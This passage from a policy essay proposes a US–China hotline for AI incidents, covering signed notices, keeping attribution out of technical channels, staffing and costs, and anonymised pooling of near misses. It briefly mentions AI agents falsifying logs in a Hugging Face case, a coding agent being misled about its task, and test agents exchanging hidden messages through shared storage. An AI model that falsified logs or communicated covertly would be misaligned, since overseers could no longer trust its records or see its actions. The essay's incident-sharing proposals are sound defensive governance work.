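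Officials could reserve urgent notices for agents that are still active and for the conditions in question 3, and send everything else in a weekly bulletin. Some serious warnings would then wait several days, so any duty officer should be able to upgrade an item, and senders should say in every notice how confident they are. A false alarm would usually be easy to correct, because the sender is asking the receiver to inspect its own computers, not to retaliate.

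The receiver also needs to know that a message is genuine, especially now that AI can imitate an official's voice. The two governments could exchange digital keys in person. The American office would sign each notice with a secret key, and the Chinese office would use a matching public key to check who had signed it and whether anyone had changed it. For urgent notices, the receiver could also call back on a number agreed in advance.

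Someone could steal the secret key, so two officers should have to approve each urgent message with separate keys. Even then, an honest official could sign a notice based on false evidence, because agents may falsify logs, as those at Hugging Face tried to do. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn of attacks on the reporting infrastructure, so the channel should run on separate equipment that agents can't reach, with embassy staff as a backup.

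### How to keep accusations out

Former American diplomat Jay Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier US–China talks on AI safety sometimes turned into "energetic airings of grievances". Elmgren and Koh would prevent this by limiting notices to technical facts and handling attribution elsewhere. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends using a technical channel before any public attribution, so the two sides can exchange limited evidence and clarify their intentions.

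This rule would be hard to follow in a case like GTG-1002, where Anthropic blamed the Chinese state. The United States could still tell China that somebody had misled a coding agent about the purpose of its work, and leave the accusation to diplomats. This could help a guilty government improve its methods, so the United States should withhold details that would mainly help the attackers. It may reasonably send no private notice if the victims can protect themselves without one.

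A government could also abuse the channel by blaming its own cyberattack on a runaway agent. The field on who directed the event puts that government's denial in writing, though it won't prevent the lie. If the denial later proves false, the other side has a specific reason to distrust future notices.

### Who would be on duty?

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the line, with support from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, or the cyberspace agency could lead. Both arrangements pair diplomats with technical staff and avoid military control, under which political disputes might be more likely to interrupt the line.

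Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who know most about testing models often lack the power to act. In China, many of the best-qualified experts work at private research institutes that can't demand access to companies' models or logs, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts the annual budget of the American centre, now called CAISSI, at only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

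Cost need not stop the United States from staffing the line. Keeping one engineer on duty at all hours takes about five people. If each cost $250,000 a year, the total would be $1.25 million, or about 8% of the centre's budget. Authority is a harder problem, because leaders would have to let the duty officer send certain notices without asking permission. Developers would also have to provide a contact who answers at night. Governments that fear a junior official will reveal too much can limit that official to the less sensitive fields.

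### Pooling near misses

Near misses usually don't need a hotline, and companies may report more of them if nobody can identify the sender. There is a precedent in American aviation, where NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others since 1976, removed identifying details and shared the lessons. NASA can't punish the people who report, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports for enforcement. Sidhu and colleagues found no equivalent system in wide use for AI.

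Each country could create its own pool of incident information and exchange summaries every month. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of ongoing information sharing from formally reporting an incident to an authority. A summary might read: "Agents in three companies' tests used shared storage to exchange messages. Separating the storage stopped it." The summary wouldn't need to include company names, model names or exact dates.

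Anonymity is difficult because so few companies build frontier models. If only one American developer runs a million agents at once, a report about a million agents identifies that developer. The pool could wait until three companies had reported the same problem, but an unusual failure might then stay secret for months. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's observation from late May might not have left the pool before the break-in. A better rule would let a company release a single case early if it approves the wording.

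A trusted third party could combine reports from the United States and China. Singapore, for example, could employ a small team to compare them and tell each side only about the patterns, so companies would not have to send their original reports to the other country's government. The companies would still have to trust Singapore, and a collection of unrepaired weaknesses would attract spies. The team could reduce that risk by accepting only short descriptions, deleting them after comparison and excluding unrepaired software flaws.

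Companies might still submit only trivial cases. Neither government could detect this from anonymous summaries, so outside auditors in each country would need to compare a sample of a company's internal records with the reports it submitted. The auditors could confirm to the pool's members that the reports were reasonably complete without showing the records to the rival. Until auditors have this access, a month with few reports would be only weak evidence that few near misses had occurred.
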